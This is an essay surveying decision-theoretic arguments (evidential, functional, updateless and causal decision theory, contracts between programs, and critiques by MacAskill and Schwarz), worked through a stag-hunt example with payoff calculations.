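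Treutlein sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. There are so many agents that what one does in its own part of the universe adds a negligible amount to its total value. A compromise therefore matters only because agents of other types do more for the agent's values and agents of its own type do less. The agent weights each effect by how likely it thinks any other agent is to be of that type. Suppose that under a compromise the agent gains 5 units of value from each agent of the other type and loses 2 from each agent of its own type. If another agent is of the other type with probability p, the compromise is worthwhile when 5p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/7 (about 29%).

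In Treutlein's examples, two types divide resources between their two sets of values, with diminishing returns. As the probability each type assigns to the other falls, the gains from trade fall roughly with its square if returns follow a square root, so halving the probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. If returns are logarithmic, the gains fall more slowly. Treutlein also considered adding a separate probability that other agents are similar enough to cooperate at all, but found it unnecessary because an agent can include that doubt in its beliefs about types, just as a stag hunter can combine likeness and inclination into a single probability. He leaves open what agents would do if they did not cooperate, which is the problem of the base rate q on a larger scale.

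*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AI systems. It sketches a model of decision-making on which agents should plausibly expect to be correlated much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, an agent's decision to compromise is mostly evidence that others who share its values will compromise too, which counts against compromising. This objection is weaker in the stag hunt, where both hunters want the same outcome and similar values would, if anything, help.

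Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that evidential agents will give up some payoff to learn whether their correlations are high enough to make a deal worthwhile, provided that the sacrifice is small and the evidence could change their decision. Suppose a hunter thinks that its partner's probability of following it to the stag is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average is 0.7, so it hunts hare and gets 3. If it could learn which figure is right, it would hunt stag for 3.6 in one case and hare for 3 in the other. That averages 3.3, so the information is worth up to 0.3.

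### Agents that learn who is like them

So far the joint beliefs have either come from an inductor's market or been stipulated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that learn them as part of learning about the world. A standard learning agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them only on what it perceives. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each a complete description of the agent's behaviour and everything else, and updates them on its own actions as well as its perceptions.

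The four entries in the earlier price table can be read as the weights of four universes. When the agent considers hunting stag, it rules out the two universes in which it hunts hare. The remaining weights are 0.40 and 0.10, so the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8 and hunting stag is worth 3.2. The paper describes such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. The agent is uncertain about its own policy, so it needs no counterpossible.

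The weight given to universes in which the hunters act alike therefore matters. The agents in the paper start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. If two agents are similar, one description can cover much of both, so a universe containing them is simpler than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that, under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. On this view, an agent with this prior will expect some similarity without that assumption being built in.

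The theorem does not establish that the link is strong enough for a stag hunt. Suppose that "run the first hunter's program again" takes ten bits to write and that each bit halves the weight. A copy then has a weight of about 0.1%, which is far more than any one unrelated thousand-bit program has, but all the other possible partners together may outweigh it. The amount of shared information also does not distinguish a copy from a partner who always does the opposite of the agent and would leave it hunting stag alone.

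Experience can correct an agent's prior. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet when there are several agents, because each agent's hypotheses must include the other agents, whose behaviour depends on their own hypotheses about it. The paper constructs an idealized predictor that meets the condition. The agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium that reflects how similar they actually are.

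Convergence applies only to what actually happens. Two hunters who each start out thinking the other is 70% likely to follow them will both hunt hare and learn to predict this perfectly, without either necessarily discovering what would happen if it hunted stag. Embedded agents also update on what they observe, so in the lopsided hunt a small agent would hunt hare even with a copy of itself.

### The smoking lesion again

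Followers of FDT object that a conditional probability doesn't distinguish between a partner who reasons as the agent does and one who merely happens to match it. They compare counting such a match as dependence to giving up smoking because of the lesion. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, as having agents choose as if they controlled the outputs of their algorithms, and evidence about a partner's choice does not give an agent control over that choice.

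Suppose everyone has sound knees in half the villages and bad knees in the other half. Villagers with sound knees hunt stag 90% of the time, and those with bad knees 10%. Two hunters from the same village do not know which kind of knees they have. If one of them hunts stag, it is 90% likely that the villagers have sound knees, so its partner hunts stag with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An evidential agent that took this correlation into account would value stag at 3.28 and hunt it. An FDT agent would find no shared function, assign probability 0.5 to its partner hunting stag, value stag at 2 and hunt hare.

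Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a hunter should examine its knees before choosing. If they are bad, the partner's are bad too, and the partner hunts stag 10% of the time. If they are sound, the partner hunts stag 90% of the time. Neither probability depends on the hunter's choice, so the choice adds no further evidence, and evidential and functional agents choose alike. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because in the smoking lesion problem the lesion would have to work through an urge, or tickle, that a smoker could notice before deciding.

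The link between two reasoners does not vanish in this way. A hunter can inspect its knees, tastes, memories and even source code, but it can't know the result of its deliberation before it has deliberated. It is still uncertain about a calculation, and a partner who reasons similarly is working through much of the same calculation. In a passage that *Logical Correlation* quotes, Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation does not rely on a common cause of everyone's decisions, and that "the correlation may be viewed as logical". On this view, an evidential agent can ignore its knees and still treat its choice as evidence about the choice of a partner with slightly different beliefs. A strict reading of FDT would give that partner a separate node and a dependence of zero.

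The reply works best for agents that know themselves well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* traces the similarities between agents partly to a shared origin, such as the same genes or the same underlying AI model. It explains the resulting beliefs by common causes, as in the lesion case. A hunter that cannot inspect its own design will treat its choice as evidence about that design, and so about a partner with the same origin. FDT's proponents would first ask whether the design affects the choice through the hunter's reasoning or bypasses it.

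An evidential agent that receives the termite letter pays no matter how well it knows its own tastes and urges. Dai's version refuses because it doesn't update on the letter. It judges policies from the standpoint before any letter arrives. A policy of paying doesn't change the chance of termites, and it costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

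## Coordinating through a third program that both agents run

The dispute over the smoking lesion is about whether a hunter controls its partner's choice or only has evidence about it. One commenter on *Logical Correlation* rejects talk of control because different programs "almost never control each other". They can coordinate if each agrees to follow the same third program, which the commenter calls a contract. Proponents also call a contract an "adjudicator" if it is itself an agent that can examine a situation and work out what to do.

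The comment responded to *Logical Correlation*, a post that proposes a formula for measuring how alike two programs are. The formula compares the programs' outputs and then the contents of their memory at each step, giving later steps more weight. The post notes that if one program is a mirror image of another, moving right through its memory whenever the other moves left, the formula rates them as very different although they do the same work. The contract view needs no such comparison, because two hunters can follow the same contract even if they differ in every other respect.

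A puzzle about exact copies illustrates why proponents avoid talk of control. Five distant rooms have the numbers 1 to 5 on their outer doors. A room contains a copy of the agent if and only if the room's number is within one of the whole number the copy would write on a blackboard there. If the agent's program writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 1, there are copies in rooms 1 and 2, and if it writes 9 there are none. The program's choice determines which copies exist, so no copy can be said to control the others. The program is more naturally described as acting through whichever copies exist, and a contract acts in the same way through whichever hunters follow it.

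### How two hunters adopt a contract

Agents adopt and use a contract in four steps:

1. Each agent learns something about the other, perhaps by reading its code or by knowing which customs it grew up with.
2. From their common knowledge, each identifies a computation that both would follow. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.)
3. Each gives that computation influence over its choice before finding out what the computation will return.
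4. Each runs the computation and does what it says.

Suppose one hunter runs a rulebook with thousands of special cases and the other runs a program that has learned from experience. They share no code, but both can run a short program that checks the four combinations of choices for one that is best for both hunters and returns each hunter's part in it. If there is no such combination, the program returns hare. With the payoffs used here, hunting stag together is best for both and gives each hunter 4, so the program returns stag. Both hunters follow its output, and neither needs to understand how the other normally thinks.

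Stag is safe only if four things are common knowledge: the payoffs and which contract applies, that both hunters can run the contract, that they will interpret its instructions in the same way, and that each will obey it or is likely enough to. It isn't enough for them to be true. Suppose both hunters have adopted the contract and the agent knows this, but the partner thinks it only 70% likely that the agent has adopted it. The partner expects 2.8 from stag and is tempted to hunt hare, so an agent who realizes this should hunt hare too.

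Two programs that can read each other's code can adopt a third program as a contract. Each searches for a proof that both will do what the contract tells them, and if it finds the proof, it runs the contract and obeys. Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, as it did for the two cautious programs. Neither program has to prove anything about what the contract will say, so they can commit to a procedure too complicated for either to analyse. The proofs also stay short, because the programs decide whether to obey the contract separately from working out what it tells them to do.

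### How much influence each agent gives it

A contract need not govern everything an agent does. Suppose the agent obeys it with probability a and the partner obeys it with probability b, independently, and that each hunts hare when it does not obey. If the contract returns hare, each gets 3. If it returns stag, the agent's expected payoff is

3 + a(4b − 3)

and the partner's is 3 + b(4a − 3). The agent gains from a contract that returns stag only if b is above 0.75, the same threshold as for the dependence strength d when the partner otherwise hunts hare (q = 0). When the agent is obeying the contract, b plays the role of d.

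| Agent's probability of obeying (a) | Partner's probability of obeying (b) | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

In the third row, a contract that maximizes the hunters' total payoff would return stag, since 6.5 is more than 6, but the more obedient hunter would be worse off than if it had hunted hare alone. A contract may be designed for goals that the agents who follow it don't share, so an agent has to know those goals before letting the contract influence its choice.

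In these terms, partial overlap between two programs depends on which computation both consult and how much weight each gives it, not on how similar the programs are overall. A partner that shares 99% of the agent's code but ignores the contract has b = 0, while a partner that shares only the contract may have b = 1. The agent still has to estimate b, which may be hard, but b describes one specific fact about the partner.

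The view also deals with Soto's warning that an agent who thinks for too long may learn its partner's choice and so lose the link between their decisions. A contract uses only what both agents know about each other, so an agent's later private reasoning doesn't change the contract's answer, and the link survives as long as the agent still obeys the contract.

Agents may also follow many small contracts at once, each with a slight influence on what they do. Proponents expect this to be the usual case, but the stag hunt shows a difficulty. Suppose ten contracts each determine a hunter's choice with probability 0.1, independently for the two hunters. If a contract determines the agent's choice, there is only a 10% chance that it also determines the partner's. Returning stag is therefore worthwhile for that contract only if at least seven of the other nine also return stag. The contracts thus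 face a stag hunt among themselves, unless they share a further contract or the hunters let a single contract settle each question.

### Social norms

The commenter on *Logical Correlation* gives social norms as an example of contracts. Laws, moral principles and rules of conduct may also coordinate people who are otherwise very different, since each governs a narrow part of many people's behaviour. For example, a nervous hunter and a bold one who both follow a custom of staying at their posts during a stag hunt will do the same thing. Neither needs to know the other's temperament, as long as each knows that the other follows the custom.

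Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, explains norms differently, treating the social contract as a collection of conventions backed by legal or social sanctions. A sanction works by changing the payoffs. If the valley fines every hare hunter 1, hare is worth 2, and stag becomes the better choice once the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt it, instead of 75%. The fine gives a CDT agent the same reason to hunt stag as anyone else, and it requires no shared computation. A contract that works as a shared program leaves the payoffs unchanged and affects only hunters who let it determine their choice. Most actual norms probably work in both ways, so the fact that people keep them is weak evidence that people coordinate through shared programs.

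Voting raises a related doubt, because hardly anyone votes on the basis of a formal argument about correlated decisions. Many people vote because they think of themselves as voters, so they coordinate without reasoning about each other's decisions. In the stag hunt, a partner who always hunts stag out of habit is as good for the agent as one who follows a contract, until circumstances change. If the stag has left the valley, hunters whose contract has them check for tracks will all switch to hare, while the habitual hunter will keep hunting stag.

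### Choosing among contracts

Hunters usually have more than one contract available. One might require everybody to play the combination that is best for all, and another might require everybody to take the safest option. If both hunters adopt the first, they get 4 each, and if both adopt the second, they get 3 each. A hunter who adopts the first while its partner adopts the second hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Choosing between these contracts is therefore the same game as the original stag hunt.

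The hunters can avoid the danger of adopting a contract alone if it takes effect only when both have adopted it. People use assurance contracts for this purpose. For example, pledges to contribute to a bridge may bind nobody until enough people have pledged. Adopting a contract by proof has the same effect, because a program that finds no proof falls back to hunting hare.

This limits the loss when coordination fails but does not ensure that it succeeds. Suppose the hunters must cover the valley's two exits. One contract sends the agent east and the partner west, and another sends them the opposite way. Each program looks for a proof that both will follow one contract, then for a proof about the other, and hunts hare if it finds neither. If the programs consider the contracts in the same order, they settle on the first and get 4 each. If they consider them in opposite orders, both hunt hare,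 even with an unlimited search. Proving that both hunters follow the agent's first contract would require proving that the partner found no proof about its own first contract. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, for the same reason that the cautious program could prove nothing about the trusting one. The programs need a shared order, and agreeing on one is itself a smaller coordination problem.

Hunters who cannot read each other's code have less information for finding a shared contract. Proponents suggest that agents who cannot communicate might look for one among simple programs, since any capable reasoner is likely to consider these early. They acknowledge that a useful contract must reason about its possible followers' situations in enough detail to determine what they should do, and that each follower must be able to trace that reasoning. A very simple contract is easy to find but may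 not specify what to do in a particular valley.

Agreement can also fail because a hunter wrongly expects its partner to reject a contract. The hunter may then never adopt the contract and so never discover the mistake, as with the embedded agents that settle on hare.

### Obeying only when the answer suits

Agents that run a contract learn its answer and may then ignore it. In the ordinary stag hunt they have little reason to, because a hunter who expects its partner to obey wants to obey as well. In the lopsided hunt, stag is worth 6 to the large hunter and 2.5 to the small one, while hare is worth 3 to either, so the small hunter prefers to ignore an instruction to hunt stag. If it obeys only when the contract returns hare, the contract has no influence on it, because it hunts hare either way. A contract that accounts for this returns hare to the large hunter too, and both get 3.

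The standard reply is that an agent should decide whether to commit to a contract, not whether to accept each result. The contract's influence should be fixed before anyone knows the result. This might also prevent commitment races, in which each agent hurries to bind itself first so that the other has to adapt, because an agent that promises to obey a computation without knowing its answer has not committed to any particular demand.

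This reply works for hunters who adopt the contract before learning their size, since hunting stag in both positions is worth 4.25 on average. It gives a small hunter that knows its size and never had a chance of being large no reason to adopt the contract, unless the contract offers it something. A contract could require both to hunt stag and the large hunter to hand over 1 unit of its share, leaving 5 for the large hunter and 3.5 for the small one, which is more than either gets from hare. But once the stag is dead, the large hunter would rather keep the meat, so the small hunter has to be confident that the contract will still govern its partner then.

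A sceptic in an online discussion asked how an agent knows that a large and messy partner will follow the contract "instead of laughing at you". In repeated dealings, an agent can check which contract its partner proposes and whether the partner keeps to it, but it cannot do this in a single encounter with a distant partner. The reply was that the agent's part is to follow the contract, and the contract estimates who else follows it. The contract makes that estimate for a whole class of possible partners, without using facts that only one agent knows. If 80% of the valley's hunters follow the contract and the rest hunt hare, stag is worth 3.2 and the contract returns stag. At 60%, stag is worth 2.4 and the contract returns hare.

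The answer gives good results on average if the estimate is right and every follower uses it. An agent with strong private evidence that this partner is one of the other 20% still loses 3 by obeying. The argument for obeying in that case is the one UDT gives for paying in counterfactual mugging, and it will not persuade an agent who rejects that reasoning.

The sceptic also asked what the contract would be when a single predictor is involved. In the example, a predictor in a region the agent can never contact will give $1 million to charity if the agent burns $1,000, and only $1,000 if it does not. The defender replied that the contract is the fact of this arrangement, which determines what the agent should do and what the predictor gives. The defender conceded that the idea of a contract adds little here, and that it helps more when a contract has to examine a situation and work out a response.

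### Whether FDT already covers the case

A contract seems easy to express in FDT's terms. The graph has one node for the contract's output, with arrows to both hunters' choices, which makes the two choices subjunctively dependent on that node. This works if the contract is the agent making the decision. An adjudicator that reasons by FDT would choose the best output given that both hunters will act on it, so it would return stag.

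FDT's formula works less well from either hunter's point of view, because it has an agent vary the output of its own decision function, and the hunters' functions differ. One consults the contract from within a rulebook and the other from within a learned program. On a strict reading, a hunter that supposes its own function returns hare has no reason to suppose that the contract returned hare, because the hunter might have disobeyed the contract. FDT can therefore determine what the contract should return, but not whether a hunter should adopt it. The hunters make that choice with different programs, so each must still work out whether the other's choice is correlated with its own.

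Soares's advice to reduce a problem to a simple algorithm that others are likely to share is close to the contract view. However, he looks for an algorithm that two people already contain, whereas agents build a contract from what they know about each other. This difference affects how to treat information. It is often unclear how much information is built into an agent's decision algorithm and how much the algorithm receives as input, and the choice affects which agents can share it. In the lopsided hunt, a large partner cannot share an algorithm that has "I am small" built in. Proponents of contracts build in only common knowledge, meaning whatever both hunters know about each other, and treat each hunter's own circumstances as input.

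Nesov moves further from shared code. He says that most of what is strange about FDT comes from explaining the environment with limited computations that capture information about it but need not literally exist in it. On this view, a hunter's accurate model of its partner could link their choices even if the partner contains nothing that resembles the model. The commenter on *Logical Correlation* similarly compares how a contract affects the world to how arithmetic determines what a calculator shows. This extends the idea to partners who have never agreed to anything, but it removes the clear test that a contract seemed to provide, which was whether both hunters actually run the same program.

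## The objection that there is no fact about who shares an algorithm

FDT needs there to be a fact about whether two hunters compute the same function, and the contract view needs there to be a fact about whether both run the same third program. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there are no such facts. If he is right, the dependence strength d has no definite value for a partner who differs slightly from the agent, and perhaps not for any partner.

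### The calculator with the wrong signs

MacAskill imagines two calculators that differ only in when they show a minus sign. The second, which comes from a foreign country, shows one exactly when the first doesn't. If someone enters 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second −7336. If people in the foreign country read the minus sign in the usual way, the second calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, which is a different algorithm. If they instead put a minus sign in front of positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

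The machines are the same in both stories, so MacAskill concludes that a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. He thinks this holds even when a predictor simulates the agent, and he expects the same problem for any account of when two processes run similar algorithms.

Two hunters can differ in the same way. Suppose the agent's calculation ends in a 1 or a 0, and the agent goes to its post to wait for the stag if it ends in a 1. The partner has the same design, except that its calculation always ends in the opposite digit and it goes to its post on a 0. The two always act alike, but they compute opposite functions if the digits count as the outputs. An FDT agent that compares digits might give the partner a separate node, with no arrow connecting it to the agent's own. It would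 then set d to 0 and treat the partner as a stranger. An agent that compares actions sets d to 1 and hunts stag.

One commenter on the critique replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns one into the other. A person who says "two boxes" and a simulation that prints "deux boîtes" also produce different outputs, but the problem determines which interpretation matters. They also differ in weight and speed, but neither affects what is in the boxes. In the stag hunt, the payoffs depend on who stays at their post, so the agent should compare actions and ignore the digits. This is a good answer to the calculator example.

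MacAskill gives a version of the argument that is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states. There are many possible mappings, so very many processes run very many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, imagining that the algorithm gave a different output would mean imagining a different economy, which would change the value of the agent's options for no good reason.

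The payoffs determine how to interpret a partner's final action, but not the steps that led to it. Suppose the agent would hunt stag with this partner if hare were worth at most 3.6, and the partner would do so if hare were worth at most 3.3. Hare is worth 3, so both hunt stag. If a mapping only has to fit the hunt they actually face, the two compute the same function and d is 1. But by that standard, a hunter who hunts stag whenever the sky is clear also computes the same function, provided the sky is clear today. Requiring the mapping to fit what each would do at other payoffs rules out that hunter, but it also rules out the partner, because at 3.5 the agent would hunt stag and the partner would not. On a strict reading of FDT, d is then 0.

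Abram Demski, a decision theorist who had commented on MacAskill's draft, agreed that this is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account must not imply that nearly everything runs nearly every algorithm. He gave two reasons for not giving up. First, people who think that minds are computations already need a fact about which computation a physical thing is running, for instance to say whether an animal suffers. This gives them, but not others, a reason to hope that such an account exists. Second, Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so they could treat the dependences in the same way, though he granted that more indeterminacy is worse than less. If the dependences are subjective, the lack of an objective fact is no longer an objection, but two hunters may have different values of d for the same pair of programs, as Soto's allies did.

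### Predictions and mere regularities

MacAskill also points out that a predictor rarely needs to run the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English both, and the predictor might know only the agent's nationality. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

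Several commenters accepted the result, reasoning that an English agent cannot become Scottish by taking one box, so it may as well have the extra $1,000. Demski thought the prediction might still depend weakly on the agent's choice. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they choose. If the agent is one of them, imagining a different choice by the agent means imagining a different choice by all of them, which might or might not be enough to change the prediction.

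Suppose that in the stag hunt the partner goes to its post only if most people in the agent's village hunt stag. Suppose also that 30% of the village hunts stag, and that when the agent imagines choosing stag, it must imagine another 10% of the village doing the same. The total is then 40%, so the partner stays away and stag is worth nothing. If 45% hunt stag to begin with, the extra 10% brings the total to 55%, so the partner comes and stag is worth 4. The agent therefore needs to know exactly which villagers' reasoning varies with its own, and MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about that.

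MacAskill next objects that FDT's recommendation can depend on small physical differences. Suppose that a process like the smoking lesion causes some people to take one box and also causes money to appear in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it would with any common cause. Now suppose that the process leads to money in the box through a helper, who examines the process, predicts the choice and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill assumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box. In intermediate cases, the helper only partly understands what they are doing, and at some point a tiny change in the helper would reverse what the agent ought to do under FDT.

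A commenter who worked at MIRI replied that in both versions the process comes before the agent's decision and does not depend on it, so FDT takes both boxes throughout. He and Demski also argued that every decision theory has thresholds. Nobody finds it strange that, as the price of one hotel slowly rises, a traveller at some point switches to another.

The hotel comparison works only if the values change gradually. Near the point where the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which the traveller picks. The stag hunt is similar if d can take any value. With a partner who otherwise hunts hare, stag is worth 3.04 at d = 0.76 and 2.96 at d = 0.74, so an agent who slightly misjudges the partner loses very little. But subjunctive dependence, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, holds only between systems that compute the same function. If changing one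 line of the partner's code makes the partner compute a different function, the value of stag drops from 4 to 0 in one step. MacAskill's objection is therefore much stronger against an all-or-nothing test than against a theory in which dependence fades gradually.

### If the function returned something else

Even if everyone agreed on who computes which function, an FDT agent would still have to suppose that its own function returns an output it does not return. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this part of the theory is inadequate. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he describes three problems.

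The first is that every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood, which also makes spurious proofs possible. Mathematicians rely on this in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the assumption they want to refute. If FDT agents reasoned this way, supposing that FDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply that the closed box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars or anything else. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 may contain no atoms and nothing of value.

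The second problem is that the agent's beliefs become incoherent. While the agent supposes that its function returns stag, it is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function returns hare. No ordinary probability function allows this. Demski thinks logical inductors largely answer this objection, since they need not be certain of everything that follows from the axioms. But he concedes that so far they provide only a kind of evidential conditional, which matches FDT in only some problems.

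Schwarz's third problem matters most for partly similar partners. A supposition about a function is not limited to one time and place, so it is unclear how far it extends. FDT might return one act for problem P and another for problem P′. If we suppose that it returns a different act for P, it is unclear whether its answer to P′ changes too. If it does, an agent might choose an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′.

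Suppose the partner runs exactly the agent's program but lives nearer to the hares, so hare is worth 3.1 to it. The agent faces P and the partner faces P′. If the program's answer to P′ stays the same when its answer to P changes, the agent's choice has no bearing on that of a hunter with identical code, and d is 0. If the answer to P′ changes too, d may be 1, but then the agent needs a reason to stop extending the correlation to other problems at some point, since hare could be worth 3.5 or 3.9 to the partner, or the partner could be playing the prisoner's dilemma. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem here because it chooses a whole policy, which settles the program's answers to P and P′ together. It does not avoid the problem if the partner's program has 3.1 built into its code, because that is a different program with its own policy.

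Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to show what can go wrong when the supposition extends to everyone who follows FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his place has no children and a much better life. One commenter objected that the case is inconsistent, because if every ancestor had reasoned this way without error, the chain of reasons could never have started. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice to be only likely to match the son's.

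In this case, the father plays the role of the partner. If he disliked the idea of children a little less than his son does, the two men applied the same theory to different preferences. On a strict reading of FDT, their choices are separate nodes and the son remains childless, while on a looser reading the son becomes a father and is miserable. Schwarz's example is therefore strongest against the looser reading, which FDT needs in order to recommend stag with a partner who differs slightly.

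Schwarz also asks why an FDT agent should suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses stag, which is an ordinary possibility. But this implies nothing about its partner, so the agent would still have to decide whether to suppose that its partner is different too.

### What to hold fixed

A puzzle that predates FDT isolates this last difficulty. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky set out FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory, which extends causal graphs and treats the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with others. He proposed that one computation depends on another if supposing various outputs for the second lets us infer new facts about the first. Gary Drescher found a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

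Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. D is the statement that the agent will take only the large box if it sees $1,000,000 there, and E is the statement that some extremely distant digit of pi is zero. An infallible predictor has worked out whether each statement is true, and it puts the million in the large box if and only if exactly one of them is. The agent sees the million, so it knows that exactly one is true. If it supposes that it takes both boxes, then D is false, so E must be true. On Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on the agent's choice, and an agent who cared enough about the digit would take both boxes to make it zero.

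This reasoning is plainly wrong. As Drescher pointed out, if many agents faced the problem with different digits, the digit would be zero in about a tenth of cases whether they took one box or both. The agent mistakenly kept "D or E but not both" fixed and let E change. It should have kept E fixed and let "D or E but not both" change, in which case the large box would have been empty. But D, E and the combined statement are all settled by logic or by what the agent sees, and logic doesn't determine which of them should change.

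The same choice determines which partners depend on the agent. Suppose a hunter knows that its partner's choice will match its own. If the hunter imagines acting differently, it must also imagine either that the partner acts differently or that the two no longer match. If it always keeps the match fixed, then every partner known to match depends on it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a partner that is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The paper will match any agent that defects, but the agent doesn't control what is written on it. If the agent always keeps the partner's choice fixed, then no partner depends on it, not even an exact copy.

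Keeping the partner's choice fixed does not give a clear answer in the stag hunt either. An agent who knows that the choices match must be as confident that its partner will hunt stag as it is that it will do so itself. If it is 80% sure of hunting stag, stag is worth 3.2 and it should hunt stag. If it is 60% sure, stag is worth 2.4 and it should hunt hare. The answer depends on how confident the agent already was about the choice it is trying to make.

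Yudkowsky proposed that when an agent imagines choosing differently, whether it should keep its match with its partner fixed depends on how it learned of the match. Suppose someone ran both programs, compared the answers and reported that they were the same. The report is then an effect of both choices, so the agent should imagine a different report and leave the partner's choice unchanged. If someone instead read both programs and saw that they must return the same answer, without working out what it was, the agent can keep the match fixed, and the partner's choice changes with its own. This rule treats the exact copy differently from the paper, but Yudkowsky admitted that it looked rather ad hoc.

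For a partner that differs by one line of code, the rule gives d = 1 if a proof shows that the line never affects a stag hunt, and d = 0 if the agent knows of the match only because someone ran both programs on this hunt. The rule is less clear if someone ran both programs on 1,000 other hunts and they agreed 990 times. Nobody has yet computed today's choices, which suggests that the agreement can count. But the evidence comes from comparing outputs, which suggests that it can't. If it counts and the partner otherwise hunts hare, stag is worth about 3.96. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to expect more from this partner than from any other with the same record.

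Drescher doubted that one can separate learning by reasoning from learning by observation. If a computer proves a theorem and a person reads the result off the screen, it is hard to say whether the person learned it by reasoning or by observation. Yudkowsky's other idea was a complete map of which mathematical facts make others true. But logical implication often runs in both directions, and a causal graph cannot contain loops. Drescher also asked why an agent that could tell which mathematical facts depend on which would need a graph, since it could work out what follows from each choice directly. Dai replied that this was roughly what he had done in the first version of UDT, which relies on a "mathematical intuition" for the answer. UDT therefore moves the puzzle into the mathematical intuition without solving it.

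### Do other theories have the same trouble?

FDT's defenders often reply that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature already fix the agent's act, so to imagine a different act one must change the past or break a law. Demski went further in his response to MacAskill, arguing that physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent must also reason about mathematical impossibilities. Another commenter answered that one can describe a physical system by its state at each moment and calculate what would follow if that state suddenly changed, which breaks a law of nature but gives a well-defined result. Demski then withdrew his argument.

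Schwarz has a different reason for denying that CDT involves impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent imagines its act changing while the output of its decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists consider taking one box, they imagine a world in which the agent's decision function returns "one box".

The comparison with CDT fails in the stag hunt because CDT has a definite rule about partners. Changing the agent's own state at the moment of choice does not change the partner, whether the partner is a copy, a near copy or a stranger. One may dislike this rule, but it still applies in the same way when one line of the partner's code changes.

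A weaker version of the comparison is more convincing. CDT also takes its causal graph as given and leaves open how an agent learns it. Demski imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The simulation changes its move whenever the robot does, so the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. A robot could learn in the same way that a near copy follows it 90% of the time, and then hunt stag. But Demski warns that a graph learned this way might be an accident with no principle behind it. The method also doesn't help hunters who meet only once.

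Other defenders point out that people reason this way in practice. Drescher quotes Yudkowsky's observation that mathematicians believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They did not treat this implication like "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", although both are valid. The example makes it plausible that some logical conditionals are more meaningful than others. It helps less with Drescher's puzzle, because the mathematicians wanted to know whether the theorem was true and did not need to decide which other facts would have been different if the conjecture had been false. They also had a proof connecting the two statements, which a hunter facing a slightly different partner usually lacks.

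Some cases of sharing an algorithm are clear even if the boundary is vague. If two hunters are physically identical, any interpretation on which one runs a certain algorithm implies that the other does too, unless it treats identical things differently for no physical reason. So we can say that such hunters should choose stag without settling where the boundary lies. This reply covers the cases that motivated FDT, but not the partner who differs slightly, who is on the boundary by definition. Demski therefore treats the failures as requirements that a future account of logical counterfactuals has to meet. He thinks it is reasonable to handle strong predictors first and look for ways to extend the method later.

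MacAskill grants that very major work might produce a version of FDT that overcomes these problems, but he sees little reason to attempt it. He argues that any version would violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box, because agents who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100. Demski replied that one should judge the policy by the odds before the prediction, as one judges a bet by the odds before the dice fall.

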